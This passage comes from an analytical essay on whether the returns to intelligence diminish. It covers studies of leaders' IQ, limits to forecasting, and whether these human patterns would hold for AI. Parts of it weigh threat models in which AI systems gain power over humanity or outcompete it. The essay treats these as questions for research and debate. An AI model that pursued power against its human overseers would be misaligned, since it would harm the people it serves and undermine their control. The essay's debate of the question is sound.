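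This makes it unlikely that boards ran out of willing candidates with better traits. But it is weaker evidence about the very brightest people, because a man could be among the 18,000 with a test score near +1 SD and high noncognitive ability. Working in management also doesn't prove that someone wants to run the company, since a department head may have turned down promotion to spend evenings with his children.

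Some career choices are evidence about the returns to intelligence. A gifted mathematician might stay in mathematics because her ability makes more difference there than it would in business. Her choice would then suggest that business rewards her kind of ability less than mathematics does, but not that each further gain in ability brings a smaller reward in business. If she stays because she loves the subject, we can't infer from her choice how she would have done in business.

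### Drive and personality

Among people who do want to lead, test scores predict success only weakly. *Can Super Smart Leaders Suffer From Too Much of a Good Thing?* (Antonakis, House and Simonton, 2017) cites a 2004 meta-analysis by Timothy Judge, Amy Colbert and Remus Ilies, which pooled the results of earlier studies and found a correlation of 0.17 between intelligence test scores and ratings of leaders, such as how effective they seem. If two leaders are two standard deviations apart on the test, a correlation of that size means the higher scorer gets the better rating about 60% of the time.

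Traits other than intelligence also help predict who reaches the top and how well they lead. Noncognitive ability counted for nearly twice as much as test scores in predicting which Swedes became chief executives. Antonakis and his co-authors also gave a personality questionnaire to 379 middle managers, and were surprised by how much agreeableness mattered. Among the 171 managers with complete data, those one SD higher in agreeableness were rated about a third of an SD higher on the main kinds of effective leadership. In estimates for all 379, the effect was about half as large. Conscientiousness, the tendency to be organised and hard-working, made almost no difference.

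Drive is harder to study because people without it rarely get far enough for anyone to measure them as leaders. Simonton's research on American presidents illustrates the problem. His team took descriptions of 39 presidents from biographical sources, removed the identifying details and had other people score them on a list of adjectives. The scores fell into 14 broad traits, which he compared with 846 experts' ratings of the presidents' performance. Achievement drive and Machiavellianism were not associated with performance. Only the trait he calls Intellectual Brilliance was, with a correlation of 0.56.

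Ambition may still matter in politics. Nearly everyone who becomes president has a great deal of it, so differences among presidents can't show how much it helped them get there. Intellectual Brilliance is also not the same as a high test score. It combines descriptions such as curious, inventive, artistic and having wide interests, and "intelligent" is only one item on the list. In later comparisons, it predicted performance better than estimates of the presidents' IQs did. Biographers also write with hindsight, and their descriptions still reflect their admiration for a president with his name removed.

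Selection on other traits is enough to produce leaders with moderate test scores, even if each additional standard deviation of intelligence helps as much as the last. Average effects may also understate how much intelligence helps ambitious people. Another ten IQ points would give no power to a brilliant person who never applies for anything, but might give a lot to an equally brilliant party organiser. Averaging the two gives a modest effect that is too high for the first person and too low for the second. But none of these studies isolates the wish to command or the appetite for risk, so we don't know how much those traits explain.

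### Leaders who are too clever for their followers

Some psychologists think intelligence itself can hinder a leader. In 1985, Simonton developed a theory of this in four models that add one assumption at a time.

In the simplest model, a group accepts as its leader whoever seems best at solving problems. A person's influence then depends on the share of the group that is less intelligent than they are. That share is 50% for someone at the group's average, 84% at +1 SD and 98% at +2 SD. More intelligence always helps, but the gains shrink because fewer people remain to overtake.

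The second model adds that followers have to understand their leader. Simonton assumed that people can follow someone up to about one SD above them. In the third model, leaders also face criticism from everyone brighter than they are. Writing Φ(*z*) for the share of the group who score below *z*, a leader's influence is the share who can follow minus the share who can criticise:

*influence* = [Φ(*z*) − Φ(*z* − 1)] − [1 − Φ(*z*)]

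| Leader's distance above the group's average | Less intelligent but able to follow | More intelligent | Influence, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 34% | 50% | −16 |
| +0.5 SD | 38% | 31% | 7 |
| +1 SD | 34% | 16% | 18 |
| +1.2 SD | 31% | 12% | 19 |
| +2 SD | 13.6% | 2.3% | 11.3 |
| +3 SD | 2% | 0.1% | 2 |

As leaders become more intelligent, they overtake critics but lose followers at the bottom. These effects balance where the bell curve is twice as high at *z* − 1 as at *z*, which is at *z* = ½ + ln 2, or about 1.19. The best leader is therefore about 1.2 SD, or 18 IQ points, above the average. In the fourth model, that average is the group's own, so the best leader for a parliament would be brighter than the best one for a street gang.

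The theory assumes that followers can understand someone up to one SD above them, and the best gap between leader and followers comes out slightly larger than that. It therefore doesn't support the rule, sometimes drawn from it, that leaders should be at most one SD above their subordinates. The best gap is also not an upper limit, since in the table a leader at +2 SD has more influence than one at +0.5 SD. Changing the assumption has little effect on the best gap, which would rise only to about 1.35 SD if followers could understand someone two SDs above them.

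The theory depends much more on another assumption, that clever leaders do not simplify what they say. Simonton argues that simplifying may seem condescending to followers and unsophisticated to peers. But if leaders could speak plainly and keep everyone's respect, everyone would understand them, and the theory would return to its simplest model, in which more intelligence never hurts. Good teachers simplify without losing respect every day, and working out what a listener will find difficult is itself a mental skill.

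Antonakis and colleagues tested the theory on their middle managers, most of whom worked for seven multinational companies. About eight subordinates, peers and bosses rated each manager anonymously. Only 171 of the 379 managers had taken the intelligence test, the twelve-minute Wonderlic, and they averaged an IQ of 111. The researchers assumed that the subordinates averaged 106 and predicted that ratings would peak for managers with an IQ of 124, 18 points higher.

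Leadership ratings peaked at an IQ of about 120. For eight of the ten kinds of effective leadership, a curve that rises and then falls fitted better than a straight line. At an IQ of 106, ratings were rising at a rate of 0.55 SD per SD of test score, and at 128 they were falling at a rate of 0.61 SD. The total fall from the peak to 128 was only about a quarter of an SD. Because the fitted curve is symmetrical, it predicts about the same rating for a manager with an IQ of 130 as for one with an IQ of 110, which is close to the sample average.

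The curve held up in several checks. It remained when the researchers dropped a possible outlier and when they used ratings of people's satisfaction with the manager. Predictions for managers left out of the calculation were about 11% less accurate without intelligence in the model.

The evidence for a decline at the top is much weaker than the evidence for the rise before it. If the scores roughly followed a bell curve, only about ten of the 171 managers had an IQ of around 130 or more. The researchers also fitted a parabola, which has to fall after its peak. If ratings levelled off above 120, a parabola could still fit better than a straight line and show a decline that wasn't there.

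Nobody tested the subordinates, so their average of 106 is an estimate taken from the test publisher's typical scores for office workers. The peak was 14 points above that estimate, or just under one SD, which might seem to support the popular rule. But if these companies' subordinates averaged 102, the best gap would be the 18 points that Simonton predicted.

Fradera (2017) summarised the study for the British Psychological Society under the headline *Very intelligent people make less effective leaders, according to their peers and subordinates*. The last phrase is essential because the ratings measure how managers come across, and Antonakis and colleagues say that a very clever manager may be effective without seeming so. The cleverest managers were not rated worse for harmful habits, such as avoiding decisions. Antonakis told the University of Lausanne, where he works, that a very high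 IQ should be less of a problem in strategic roles, where people judge leaders mainly on results.

Promotion still depends partly on ratings from colleagues, so University of Lausanne's *The leadership IQ dilemma* raises the question of whether people above the best IQ miss out on senior jobs they would do well. That could help explain the shortage of chief executives in band 9, but the study of managers did not track promotions.

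In American elections too, Antonakis and colleagues note, the brightest presidents tended to win by the narrowest margins, although experts rate their performance more highly. They quote the psychologist Cecil Gibb, who wrote in 1969 that "the crowd prefers to be ill-governed by people it can understand". There have been too few presidents for this pattern to be more than suggestive, but it's a good reason not to treat an election as a test of how well someone would govern.

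### Power that comes with the position

A president can order an army to move whether or not the order is clever. Patel makes this point about Donald Trump, whose power he attributes to the authority of a government that hundreds of millions of people consider legitimate. The forum essay on keyholder power applies the same idea to wealth and status. It describes powerful people as having filled the world with locks that only they can open, and contrasts them with hackers, who get into a system by understanding it better than its owners do.

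When power is inherited, who holds it can depend only weakly on ability. Swedes who ran a family firm as heirs scored about half a standard deviation lower on the cognitive test than the heads of non-family firms. Adams and colleagues suggest that families choose from a narrow pool of relatives, or that growing up around the business makes up for lower scores. Some of the gap also reflects the smaller size of family firms. But the link between the traits and the size of the firm a man runs is much weaker in family-managed companies, as we would expect if some appointments depend on family ties.

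Money also keeps early winners ahead, because wealth tends to grow in proportion to what someone already has. Suppose an heir starts with 100 million and earns 5% a year, while a much better investor starts with 100,000 and earns 10%. If neither spends anything, the investor needs almost 150 years to catch up. A survey of the rich taken at any point in their lives would find the heir far ahead, even though the investor's greater ability earned a higher return every year.

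Luck can work in the same way. Adams and colleagues point out that a well-placed friend or a chance internship could start a career so early that a more talented latecomer never catches up, though they did not measure how often this happens. Antonakis and colleagues say that incumbency, the state of the economy and charisma seem to decide who wins presidential elections, and a challenger has no control over the first two.

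Intelligence still matters for gaining and holding power. Winning an election, keeping a coalition together and noticing which ally is about to defect all take thought. One reader of Patel's post made this point by asking whether a person with an IQ of 70 could become president. The Swedish data support it, since members of parliament score higher than losing candidates.

But trust also depends on other people, who may have good reasons to withhold it from someone brilliant. The essay on keyholder power argues that voters can more easily check whether a leader with fixed principles will serve them than whether a clever schemer will. A candidate who always seems to plan further ahead than everyone else may therefore lose votes because of it. Past some point, getting better at winning trust may have to include learning not to look too skilful.

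Once people have authority, intelligence may matter a good deal. Monarchs are useful evidence because most inherited the throne instead of being chosen for their ability. In Simonton's sample of 342 European monarchs, rated intelligence correlated at 0.67 with rated leadership. But the raters knew whom they were judging and may have assumed that a successful monarch must have been intelligent. Rated intelligence correlated at only 0.13 with a more objective measure, the number of notable events in a reign.

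Simonton also points out that scientists often know how to solve a problem but can't carry out the solution, because only heads of state have the power to do so. A clerk who designs a better tax system changes nothing until a finance minister adopts it. The clerk's job keeps the return to the clerk's intelligence low, and a promotion would raise it sharply.

### Real limits and hidden returns

When very able people choose physics over politics, their absence makes intelligence look less useful for gaining power than it is. Selection for drive and personality has the same effect, but a lack of drive also limits how much intelligence helps a person, because intelligence cannot replace taking part.

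Authority limits what anyone can do by thinking alone. A commoner in an absolute monarchy would not become king by gaining 30 IQ points, unless he could persuade or outwit the people who guard the throne. But this makes the return to intelligence low for outsiders at every level of ability, whereas a diminishing return starts high and shrinks. Inherited money and lucky starts mostly hide the returns to intelligence, because they keep less able people ahead of more able ones for longer than a lifetime.

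Of the four explanations, only the one based on followers' reactions directly predicts that more intelligence would eventually reduce influence. Such an effect would limit power that depends on approval, at least for people who can't or won't adapt to their audience. The best direct evidence for this effect so far comes from about ten middle managers.

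## Where more thinking stops helping

Another argument for diminishing returns is that many problems may limit what any mind can achieve, because the future is unpredictable, nobody has the relevant facts, or people already do about as well as anyone could. If the problems that matter for gaining power are like this, steps 3 and 4 could be true whatever leaders score on tests.

### Errors that double

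Barak and Edelman argue mainly from unpredictability. They call large human systems chaotic in a loose sense, meaning that small initial differences grow into large ones later. A sophisticated forecaster easily beats a rule of thumb over a short horizon, but over a long enough one nobody does, and applying the rule takes only modest skill. They compare this to weather forecasting. They also quote the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who advises forecasters to skip both "clocklike" questions, which simple rules can answer, and "cloud-like" ones, where even sophisticated models do no better than chance.

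A stick balanced on its end has the same problem. If a metre-long stick leans slightly and nobody corrects it, the lean doubles roughly every fifth of a second. After ten doublings, which take about two seconds, the lean is 1,024 times as large, so a stick that starts a hundredth of a degree off is leaning by about ten degrees.

| Starting lean | Doublings until it leans about 10° | Time |
|---|---|---|
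| 0.01° | 10 | 2 seconds |
| 0.00001° | 20 | 4 seconds |
| 0.00000001° | 30 | 6 seconds |

Each thousandfold improvement in the starting position buys only ten more doublings. In the last row the tip is off by about the width of an atom, and the stick still falls within seconds. In general,

*doublings before the forecast fails* = log₂(*largest tolerable error* / *starting error*)

Thinking harder does not add even those extra doublings if the starting error comes from the instrument, because calculation can't make a bad measurement more precise.

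A child can keep a broom upright on her palm for a minute by watching it and moving her hand, even though she can't predict where it will be in ten seconds. Prediction errors that grow over time are a much bigger obstacle to a fixed long-range plan than to a long-range goal that someone pursues by correcting mistakes as they appear.

Resources and technology can also accumulate without precise prediction. Money, factories and scientific knowledge are useful in almost any future, so a company can grow for decades without knowing which crises it will face. Unlike the weather, which keeps returning to its seasonal average, the world economy has grown for two centuries through wars and crashes that few people foresaw. Barak replied that simple methods predict such trends well, and that the rest of the future is noise, which misleads complicated methods most.

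That answer works for someone who only watches the trend, but a company that invents a much cheaper battery changes the trend. Inventing batteries is also the kind of testable work Barak and Edelman expect AI to excel at. They would reply that people will have the same AI engineers working for them. The argument from chaos doesn't settle the remaining disagreement, which is about who controls the inventions.

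Barak and Edelman also take the Swedish test scores as a sign of chaos, because doctors and lawyers, whose decisions have shorter horizons, outscore politicians and most chief executives. A reader objected that they had the horizons backwards. Richard Hamilton outlined a way to prove the Poincaré conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, long before anyone knew whether it would work, and Grigori Perelman eventually turned it into a proof. Many companies, by contrast, worry about the next quarter, and many politicians about the next election. Another reader pointed out that an AI needs only one elaborate strategy that works, so the essay has to show that practically all of them fail.

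Lawfare's *Myth of the AI Oracle* concludes that political forecasts will stay less accurate than weather forecasts, because governments react to one another's moves, while carrying an umbrella doesn't affect whether it rains. But the same feedback gives powerful people some control over what they are trying to predict. A finance minister who is about to raise a tax knows more about next year's tax rates than any forecaster.

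### The emperor's nose

Yarvin's main example in Gray Mirror, which he credits to the physicist Richard Feynman, is about missing facts. Someone asks an AI how long the Emperor of China's nose is, but nobody has ever seen it because he always wears a mask. Yarvin accepts that a very intelligent AI could guess better than any human by studying DNA evidence and portraits of the emperor's relatives, but the emperor's doctor, who has calipers, would still beat it every time.

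Some invented numbers show how firm this limit is. If nose lengths have a standard deviation of 4 mm, and the best possible guess from relatives correlates with the true length at 0.7, the typical error that remains is

4 × √(1 − 0.7²) ≈ 2.9 mm

No amount of intelligence reduces that figure without new evidence, while a cheap pair of calipers gets it below half a millimetre.

But a clever person who badly wanted to know would stop guessing and find the doctor. More intelligent people can choose better measurements, which can greatly reduce how many they need. Suppose two players with the same starting information each have to find a secret number between 1 and a million by asking yes-or-no questions. The first tries the numbers one at a time and needs about 500,000 questions on average. The second asks each time whether the number is in the upper half of the remaining range and needs about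 20, which makes this method about 25,000 times as efficient.

Nobody can reliably win that game in nineteen questions, because nineteen yes-or-no answers can distinguish only 524,288 possibilities. Thinking can greatly reduce the number of questions a player needs, but once the questions are well chosen, more thinking doesn't help. Yarvin's argument is therefore wrong about a player who still needs half a million questions. It is right about one who already needs only twenty, and he assumes that the smartest people are close to that point because he thinks few patterns remain for a greater mind to find.

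That assumption fits software poorly. Yarvin grants that a single well-crafted web request could break into some servers, but he doubts that infinite intelligence would be infinitely better at finding such requests. One of his readers replied with the example of Log4Shell, a flaw that let attackers run their own code on other people's computers. The flaw sat for years in a program used on millions of systems, and hardly anyone noticed it, although the relevant facts were in the public code.

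In laboratories and factories, new facts take longer to get. The investor Clifford Sosin argues that a smarter reasoner fills the gaps between known facts faster but "doesn't produce new facts". The economist Noah Smith, who quotes him in a 2026 article republished by Asia Times, partly agrees but thinks AI could still speed up the collection of facts. For example, a refinery could record everything its workers do and have an AI suggest small changes to try, many of which would fail. Smith adds that this depends on handling data quickly, not on raw intelligence. It also works best where a trial takes minutes, since a smarter designer can't shorten a drug trial that has to follow patients for five years.

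Yudkowsky and Soares accept that facts limit even a superintelligence. On their book's website, *Appreciating the Power of Intelligence* imagines aliens whose science is thousands of years ahead of ours, and says that even they couldn't state exactly how many hydrogen atoms the Sun contains. It adds that we couldn't predict whether the aliens' estimate would be too high or too low, because they would already have corrected for any mistake we could think of.

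### How close forecasters are to the limit

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that people already perform near the limit on many tasks. They call the remaining mistakes "irreducible error", which comes from randomness in the events themselves. They accept that machines far outperform people at chess, where speed of calculation matters, but expect few real-world tasks to resemble chess.

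Forecasters often measure error with the Brier score, the squared gap between the probability someone gave and what happened, with 1 for an event that occurs and 0 for one that doesn't. If the chance of an event, given everything anyone could know, is *p*, and a forecaster says *q*, the expected score is

*p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)²

Forecasters are often graded by Brier score, where lower is better. If a candidate has a 70% chance of winning and a forecaster says 60%, the forecaster's expected score is 0.22. Of that, 0.21 comes from the uncertainty of the election and 0.01 from the forecaster being 10 points off. Perfect judgement would remove only the 0.01. If most questions are like this, the best possible forecaster will score only slightly better than a good one.

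Narayanan and Kapoor made the testable prediction that AI would not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly when the humans work in teams with simple automated tools. They predicted the same for persuading people to act against their own interests. They admitted that their predictions need more precision, because people have minor weaknesses, such as poor calibration, that a machine might easily avoid.

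At the time, people were clearly ahead of AI at forecasting. The forecasting platform Metaculus runs a regular contest between ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best AI bots, and hides the professionals' answers from the bots. The score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probabilities the two teams gave to the actual outcome, so it converts easily into a percentage.

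| Season | Bot team's average score against the professionals | Probability the bots gave to the actual outcome, compared with the professionals |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | 11% lower |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | 9% lower |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | 16% lower |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | 18% lower |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 1.2% lower |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 0.3% lower |

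The newest figure comes from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on 1 December. The gap is small enough to count as a tie, since chance alone would produce one at least as large about 94% of the time. Four of the ten professionals still individually beat every bot, down from nine in the spring.

In 2026, an AI also won the seasonal Metaculus Cup, an open tournament, for the first time, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026). The forecaster Robert de Neufville had written in 2025 that language models could not compete with the best people on social and political questions. He changed his mind in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), though by then he was working with an AI forecasting company.

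The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench compares AI systems' forecasts with those of superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments. In October 2025, *How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, reported that superforecasters were still modestly ahead. By July 2026, the institute could not statistically distinguish several AI systems from superforecasters, according to its report *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The institute said its results fit parity better than an AI lead.

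Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, disputed that AI had even matched human forecasters. In *Not So Fast*, it argued that the human scores date from 2024 and come from people working largely alone, although teams usually do better. Some questions were also easy to answer from databases, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. On questions taken from prediction markets, where people bet on events and prices serve as probabilities, an AI can do well by copying the price. One older model's answers had a 0.994 correlation with the prices it saw. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) found that none of the forecasters on ForecastBench had beaten the price they were given by more than luck could explain.

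The Metaculus contest avoids the first two of Good Judgment's objections, because the professionals are current and can discuss each question. It gives Narayanan and Kapoor their best support, since in December 2026 AI still had no lead over a trained team. *AI is Not Normal Technology* counts forecasting among Narayanan and Kapoor's predictions that events have falsified or soon will, and that claim depends mostly on the word "soon". But bots that were gaining on people would tie with them at some point whether or not a limit was near. Only a long plateau at about the human level would suggest a limit, and the tie has lasted two seasons.

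Some evidence suggests that forecasts can still improve. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a report from the investment firm Bridgewater, describes an AI system that did worse than heavily traded prediction markets. Averaging its forecasts with the market's still beat the market alone, so the system added information that the market price lacked. People can also improve on market forecasts. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) reports an average Brier score, where lower is better, of 0.086 for its forecasters on 16 races, against 0.101 for the betting site Polymarket. That is a small sample, and the results aren't independent, because a swing towards one party on election night affects every race.

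In *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, the blogger Scott Alexander tried to estimate how much room is left for better forecasting. He was answering Daniel Reeves, who had co-written a 2010 study in which prediction markets beat simple statistical models by only 3% on sport and 6% on film takings. Alexander argued that sport is unusually hard to predict because leagues use salary caps and drafts to keep games close. In the sports data, markets scored 0.04 Brier points better than a forecaster who always says 50%. On Metaculus, where most questions are about world affairs, professionals score 0.13 points better than that baseline.

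He then used three rough analogies to guess where AI might stop improving. Suppose a market gives a 50% chance to an event that will happen. He estimated that the best possible AI would, on average, give it 54%, 56% or 62%, depending on the analogy. He admits that this is partly napkin maths, but even his highest figure is far below the 100% that perfect foresight would give. It would also be too large a lead over the market to fit the phrase "not meaningfully".

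### Chollet's optimum

In his 2017 essay, Chollet blamed the environment for holding intelligence back. In posts from March 2026, he argued more generally that intelligence itself has a best possible value, because it is a "conversion ratio" and not an unlimited quantity like height. He compared improving it to making a ball rounder, which at some point brings only marginal gains. He thinks smart people are not quite at that point yet. Smith's article in Asia Times reprints the posts.

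The number game has such an optimum, since no strategy can beat twenty questions. So Chollet is probably right that there is a best possible way to learn from evidence, at least for a given problem. But he doesn't measure how far people are from it, and the whole argument depends on that distance.

His definition also leaves out much of what would make an AI powerful. He lists faster processing, unlimited working memory and perfect recall as advantages "besides intelligence", and thinks people can mostly get them from external tools. But a mathematician who uses a notebook to extend her memory still has to find the right page and read it at human speed. Smith suspects that some regularities are too complicated for any person to hold in mind or explain to a colleague. He calls them "cloud laws" and offers language as an example. Linguists spent decades looking for simple rules that would let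 a machine converse, and language models learned to do it without anyone writing those rules down.

### Problems that look too hard

The political writer Richard Hanania thinks extra intelligence is useless on many problems because they are either too easy or too hard. In a passage that the economist Tyler Cowen reprinted and largely endorsed in *Richard Hanania on AGI risk*, he asks how the United States could bring democracy to China. He writes that someone with an IQ of 120 would give a more sensible answer than someone with an IQ of 80, but he isn't sure that an IQ of 160 would add much. He says the same about predicting the size of the world economy in 2250. He also says that no level of intelligence, at least on the scales we know, would make Xi Jinping resign and move to America.

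These examples are plausible, but a problem that is too hard for everyone alive need not have diminishing returns. The Rasch model of test questions, applied to such a problem, gives this pattern:

| Ability minus difficulty | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| −8 | 0.03% |
| −6 | 0.25% |
| −4 | 1.8% |
| −2 | 12% |
| 0 | 50% |
| +2 | 88% |
| +4 | 98% |

Each step up the scale adds more to the chance of success than the last until that chance reaches 50%. Returns diminish only after that, as the problem becomes easy. If everyone alive were between −8 and −6, the problem would look hopeless and the cleverest people would seem to do no better than anyone else, even though returns would still be increasing.

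For 87 years, mathematicians could not settle the Jacobian conjecture, a claim about polynomial equations. The most gifted people had no more success with it than anyone else. It would have been a mistake to conclude from this that more intelligence could not help, because an AI model disproved the conjecture in 2026.

Hanania's argument about China requires a different curve, one that rises between IQs of 80 and 120 and then stays flat, far below success. The curve could have that shape if the outcome depends on what a few powerful men want and nobody can change their minds. Barak and Edelman make a similar point about persuasion with the example of trying to talk a dog out of a bone. Eloquence is useless with a dog, but offering it a steak often works, and a cleverer person might think of the steak sooner. Nobody knows whether any offer would similarly sway the Chinese Communist Party.

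The distant future may also be less random than it looks. Alexander argues that someone who fully understood both AI and economics might predict with near certainty whether AI will take most human jobs by 2050, because the answer depends more on facts about technology and markets than on accidents. This argument is weaker for the forecast of the economy in 2250, since two centuries leave time for many accidents.

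### When a small edge is enough

All four limits concern how well someone can solve a problem. In a contest, the result depends on how well they do relative to a rival, so a modest advantage can be decisive even if both are far from perfect.

Chess players measure such advantages by how many pieces the stronger player can give up and still win. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that Magnus Carlsen, a former world champion, could start without a rook, worth about five pawns, and still beat most people who aren't masters. Alexander writes that when computers first overtook the world champion in 1997, a one-pawn handicap was enough to let people win again. Now it takes about 2.4 pawns. So the best players of the 1990s, who had studied the game all their lives, were at least that far from perfect play. Even a perfect player could not overcome every handicap, since a lone king can't checkmate.

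Small advantages add up over many repetitions. A player who wins 55% of rounds will win a match of 101 rounds about 84% of the time, and one of 1,001 rounds about 99.9% of the time. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026), Alexander reports a founder's claim that his AI had turned $35 into $2 million on a prediction market in seven months. Someone who wins 55% of even-money bets, and stakes a tenth of their money each time, would typically need about 2,200 bets to do the same, or about ten a day. The story is weak evidence, because people whose AI lost the $35 rarely mention it.

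Profits from trading on better knowledge tend to disappear. Yudkowsky and Soares explain that the trades themselves move the price until the knowledge no longer earns a profit. The first AI with a small edge might make a fortune, while the hundredth makes ordinary returns.

### From mathematics to politics

The dispute looks different from one kind of task to the next.

| Task | What limits a better mind | How close people are to the limit |
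|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Time and memory, since no facts are missing | Far from it |
| Chess | The pieces on the board | At least 2.4 pawns away |
| Finding flaws in software | Access to the code | Far enough to miss serious flaws for years |
| Developing drugs and materials | The speed of experiments | Unclear |
| Forecasting events a few months ahead | Chance and private information | Level with the best AI, perhaps with some room above |
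| Political strategy over decades | Chance, rivals' reactions and having only one attempt | Nobody has measured it |

The best evidence for high returns to intelligence is in the first three rows, where nothing important is hidden and a machine can check its work quickly. Short-range forecasting, where bots closed a wide gap and then drew level, is the best evidence for a ceiling. But ordinary forecasting questions may make AI look better than it is. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026), Alexander reports that experts think AI still trails top superforecasters on conditional questions, such as how a party's victory would change the chance of a stock market crash. Anyone choosing a strategy needs answers to such questions. Human experts also misjudge some things. In 2026, AI solved one of the Millennium Problems, a list of famous open problems in mathematics, though top forecasters that summer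 had given it only a 5% chance of doing so by the end of the year.

The last row matters most for power, and both sides are mostly guessing about it. History happens only once, so when a strategist succeeds, we can't tell how much was luck. Alexander writes that the Forecasting Research Institute is working with Freeciv, a free version of the strategy game Civilization, to test forecasts. Researchers can reload a saved game repeatedly and change a single decision each time. The same method could show how often a better strategist wins from the same starting position over hundreds of turns.

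## Whether the human pattern extends to AI

Steps 4 and 5 extend the argument from people to machines. Even if returns to intelligence shrink between IQs of 120 and 160, they may not keep shrinking for a mind far outside that range. An AI differs from a very clever person in other ways too, such as being easy to copy.

### The human range as a narrow slice

In the comments under Barak and Edelman's essay, one critic accepted that very clever people might have no clear advantage as leaders, but denied that this rules out an advantage for AI. Compared with the full range of possible planners, people may differ so little in planning ability that luck and personality decide who gets ahead, much as the start can decide a race between two Olympic sprinters. Planning ability could still decide the outcome between minds that are much further apart.

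Barak replied that he couldn't rule this out. Even if an IQ of 140 were little better than 120 for running a company, something new might happen at the equivalent of an IQ of 1,000. He called such a change a phase transition, the physics term for a sudden change like water boiling. He saw no evidence of one in long-term planning, but he thought there was ample evidence that processing more information helps with medium-term tasks.

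But the critic's argument doesn't depend on a phase transition. In the earlier model, where ability correlates with success at 0.3, each step up in ability helps by the same modest amount. The table extends that model beyond the human range, on an imagined scale where each step equals one human SD.

| Ability | Chance of reaching the top 1% in success if every step helps equally | Same chance if steps above +4 SD add nothing |
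|---|---|---|
| +3 SD | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| +10 SD | 76% | 12% |
| +20 SD | 99.99% | 12% |

Only about one person in 30,000 is above +4 SD, so we could hardly use data on people to distinguish the two columns. Nothing sudden happens in the middle column. An advantage that is minor between two people becomes overwhelming because the gap is much larger. Barak is right that leaders' scores don't support the middle column, but they aren't evidence for either column. Step 4 therefore needs other support, such as the unpredictability of the world.

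The range of human ability is narrower on some tasks than on others. *Returns to intelligence*, a forum post, describes a wooden puzzle whose 14 pieces form a cube. One very able man had grown up with the puzzle and never solved it. A friend who heard about it solved it in his head in about three hours. The post concludes that unassisted human brains vary enormously in what they can do. A commenter pointed out that the story is evidence about ability, not about what ability achieves in the world.

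Chess ratings cover both people and machines. Stafford, in *Superhuman intelligence already exists*, puts a beginner's rating at around 1000, Magnus Carlsen's record at 2882 and the best programs above 3600. People therefore span nearly 1,900 points, a large part of the scale, and machines have added about 700 so far. By the rating formula, Carlsen at his peak would still score only about 1.6% against a program rated 3600, or roughly one draw in 30 games. The comparison is approximate because programs earn their ratings mostly by playing one another.

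*The Tale of the Top-Tier Intellect* is a parable in which a Mr. Assi beats everyone he plays at a town's chess centre. The townspeople's games with one another could not have shown them how much better a player could be. Leaders' test scores have the same limitation, because they compare people only with other people.

### Computing's one threshold

Barak expects no second jump partly because computing has only one. A vending machine can do only a few fixed calculations. But once a machine can follow stored instructions, choose its next step based on earlier results, and use as much memory as it needs, it can run any program that any other computer can. Computer scientists call such a machine universal.

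A universal computer can be built from very simple parts. In a cellular automaton, each cell in a grid changes according to a fixed rule based only on its immediate neighbours, yet with the right rule a large enough grid can carry out any computation. Barak and Edelman mention a player who built a version of the video game Minecraft inside Minecraft. A patient person with a pencil and unlimited paper is universal too, so a person could, in principle, work out by hand anything a computer can calculate.

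In practice, a person could take too long to work out an answer for it to be useful, as when a general needs a counter-attack before the battle is lost. Suppose a chip does a million billion simple operations a second, and a person does one every ten seconds. The person would need over 300 million years to repeat one second of the chip's work.

How well a universal machine thinks also depends on the program it runs. The same laptop can run a program that plays random chess moves or one that beats Magnus Carlsen. To add up the whole numbers from 1 to a million, one program might do nearly a million additions, while another uses a better idea and multiplies 1,000,000 by 1,000,001, then halves the result.

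Barak and Edelman argue that once a system passes the threshold for universality, what it can do depends on its total resources rather than on the complexity of any single part. Many ordinary people with computers could therefore match a brilliant individual. They suspect that enough speed and parallel processing would also produce what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls "quality superintelligence", which he distinguishes from greater speed or numbers.

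If they are right, a contest between humanity and AI would depend on which side had more resources to think with, including the AI tools people control. That makes humanity more formidable than any one person, but it would also make a large enough collection of AIs formidable, even if none of them was smarter than its makers.

### Humans and chimpanzees

Many people who expect high returns to intelligence beyond the human range point to other animals. *How Smart Are Humans?*, a forum post that goes on to question this argument, summarises it as the claim that the range of possible intelligence must be very wide because humans build computers and send things into space, and animals can't. *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* (2023) also compares humans with animals to argue that intelligence is real enough for an intelligence explosion to make sense. If a brain about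 three times the size of a chimpanzee's makes that much difference, a further improvement might make as much difference again.

Barak and Edelman think language and culture matter more than the gap between an individual human and an individual chimpanzee. Since the scientific revolution, people with much the same brains as their hunter-gatherer ancestors have increased the distances they can measure by a factor of a trillion. Barak and Edelman also mention a 10,000-fold increase in economic output, which looks too high, since the usual historical estimates are a few hundred-fold since 1500. They argue that Newton achieved more than Archimedes because he was born later and had more to build on, not because he was smarter.

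The timing supports them. Our species is about 300,000 years old, and for most of that time people had large brains but no farms, writing or engines.

*Limits to Learning* applies the same idea to AI, using *The Secret of Our Success*, a 2015 book by the anthropologist Joseph Henrich. The paper points out that crows, elephants, dolphins, octopuses and apes have all reached similar limits of intelligence, and asks whether humans have really gone beyond them. One of Henrich's examples is the Burke and Wills expedition, whose leaders died in 1861 in the Australian interior, where Aboriginal people had lived for thousands of years. The explorers ate a local fern without the preparation that makes it safe, because their intelligence did not make up for their lack of local knowledge built up over generations.

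Experiments with young children offer similar evidence. In 2007, Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave a set of tests to chimpanzees, orangutans and two-year-old children. The children did about as well as the chimpanzees on problems about space, quantity and cause, but much better on social ones, such as copying a solution they had been shown. Two-year-olds' minds are still developing, so the tests don't show that adults and chimpanzees reason equally well.

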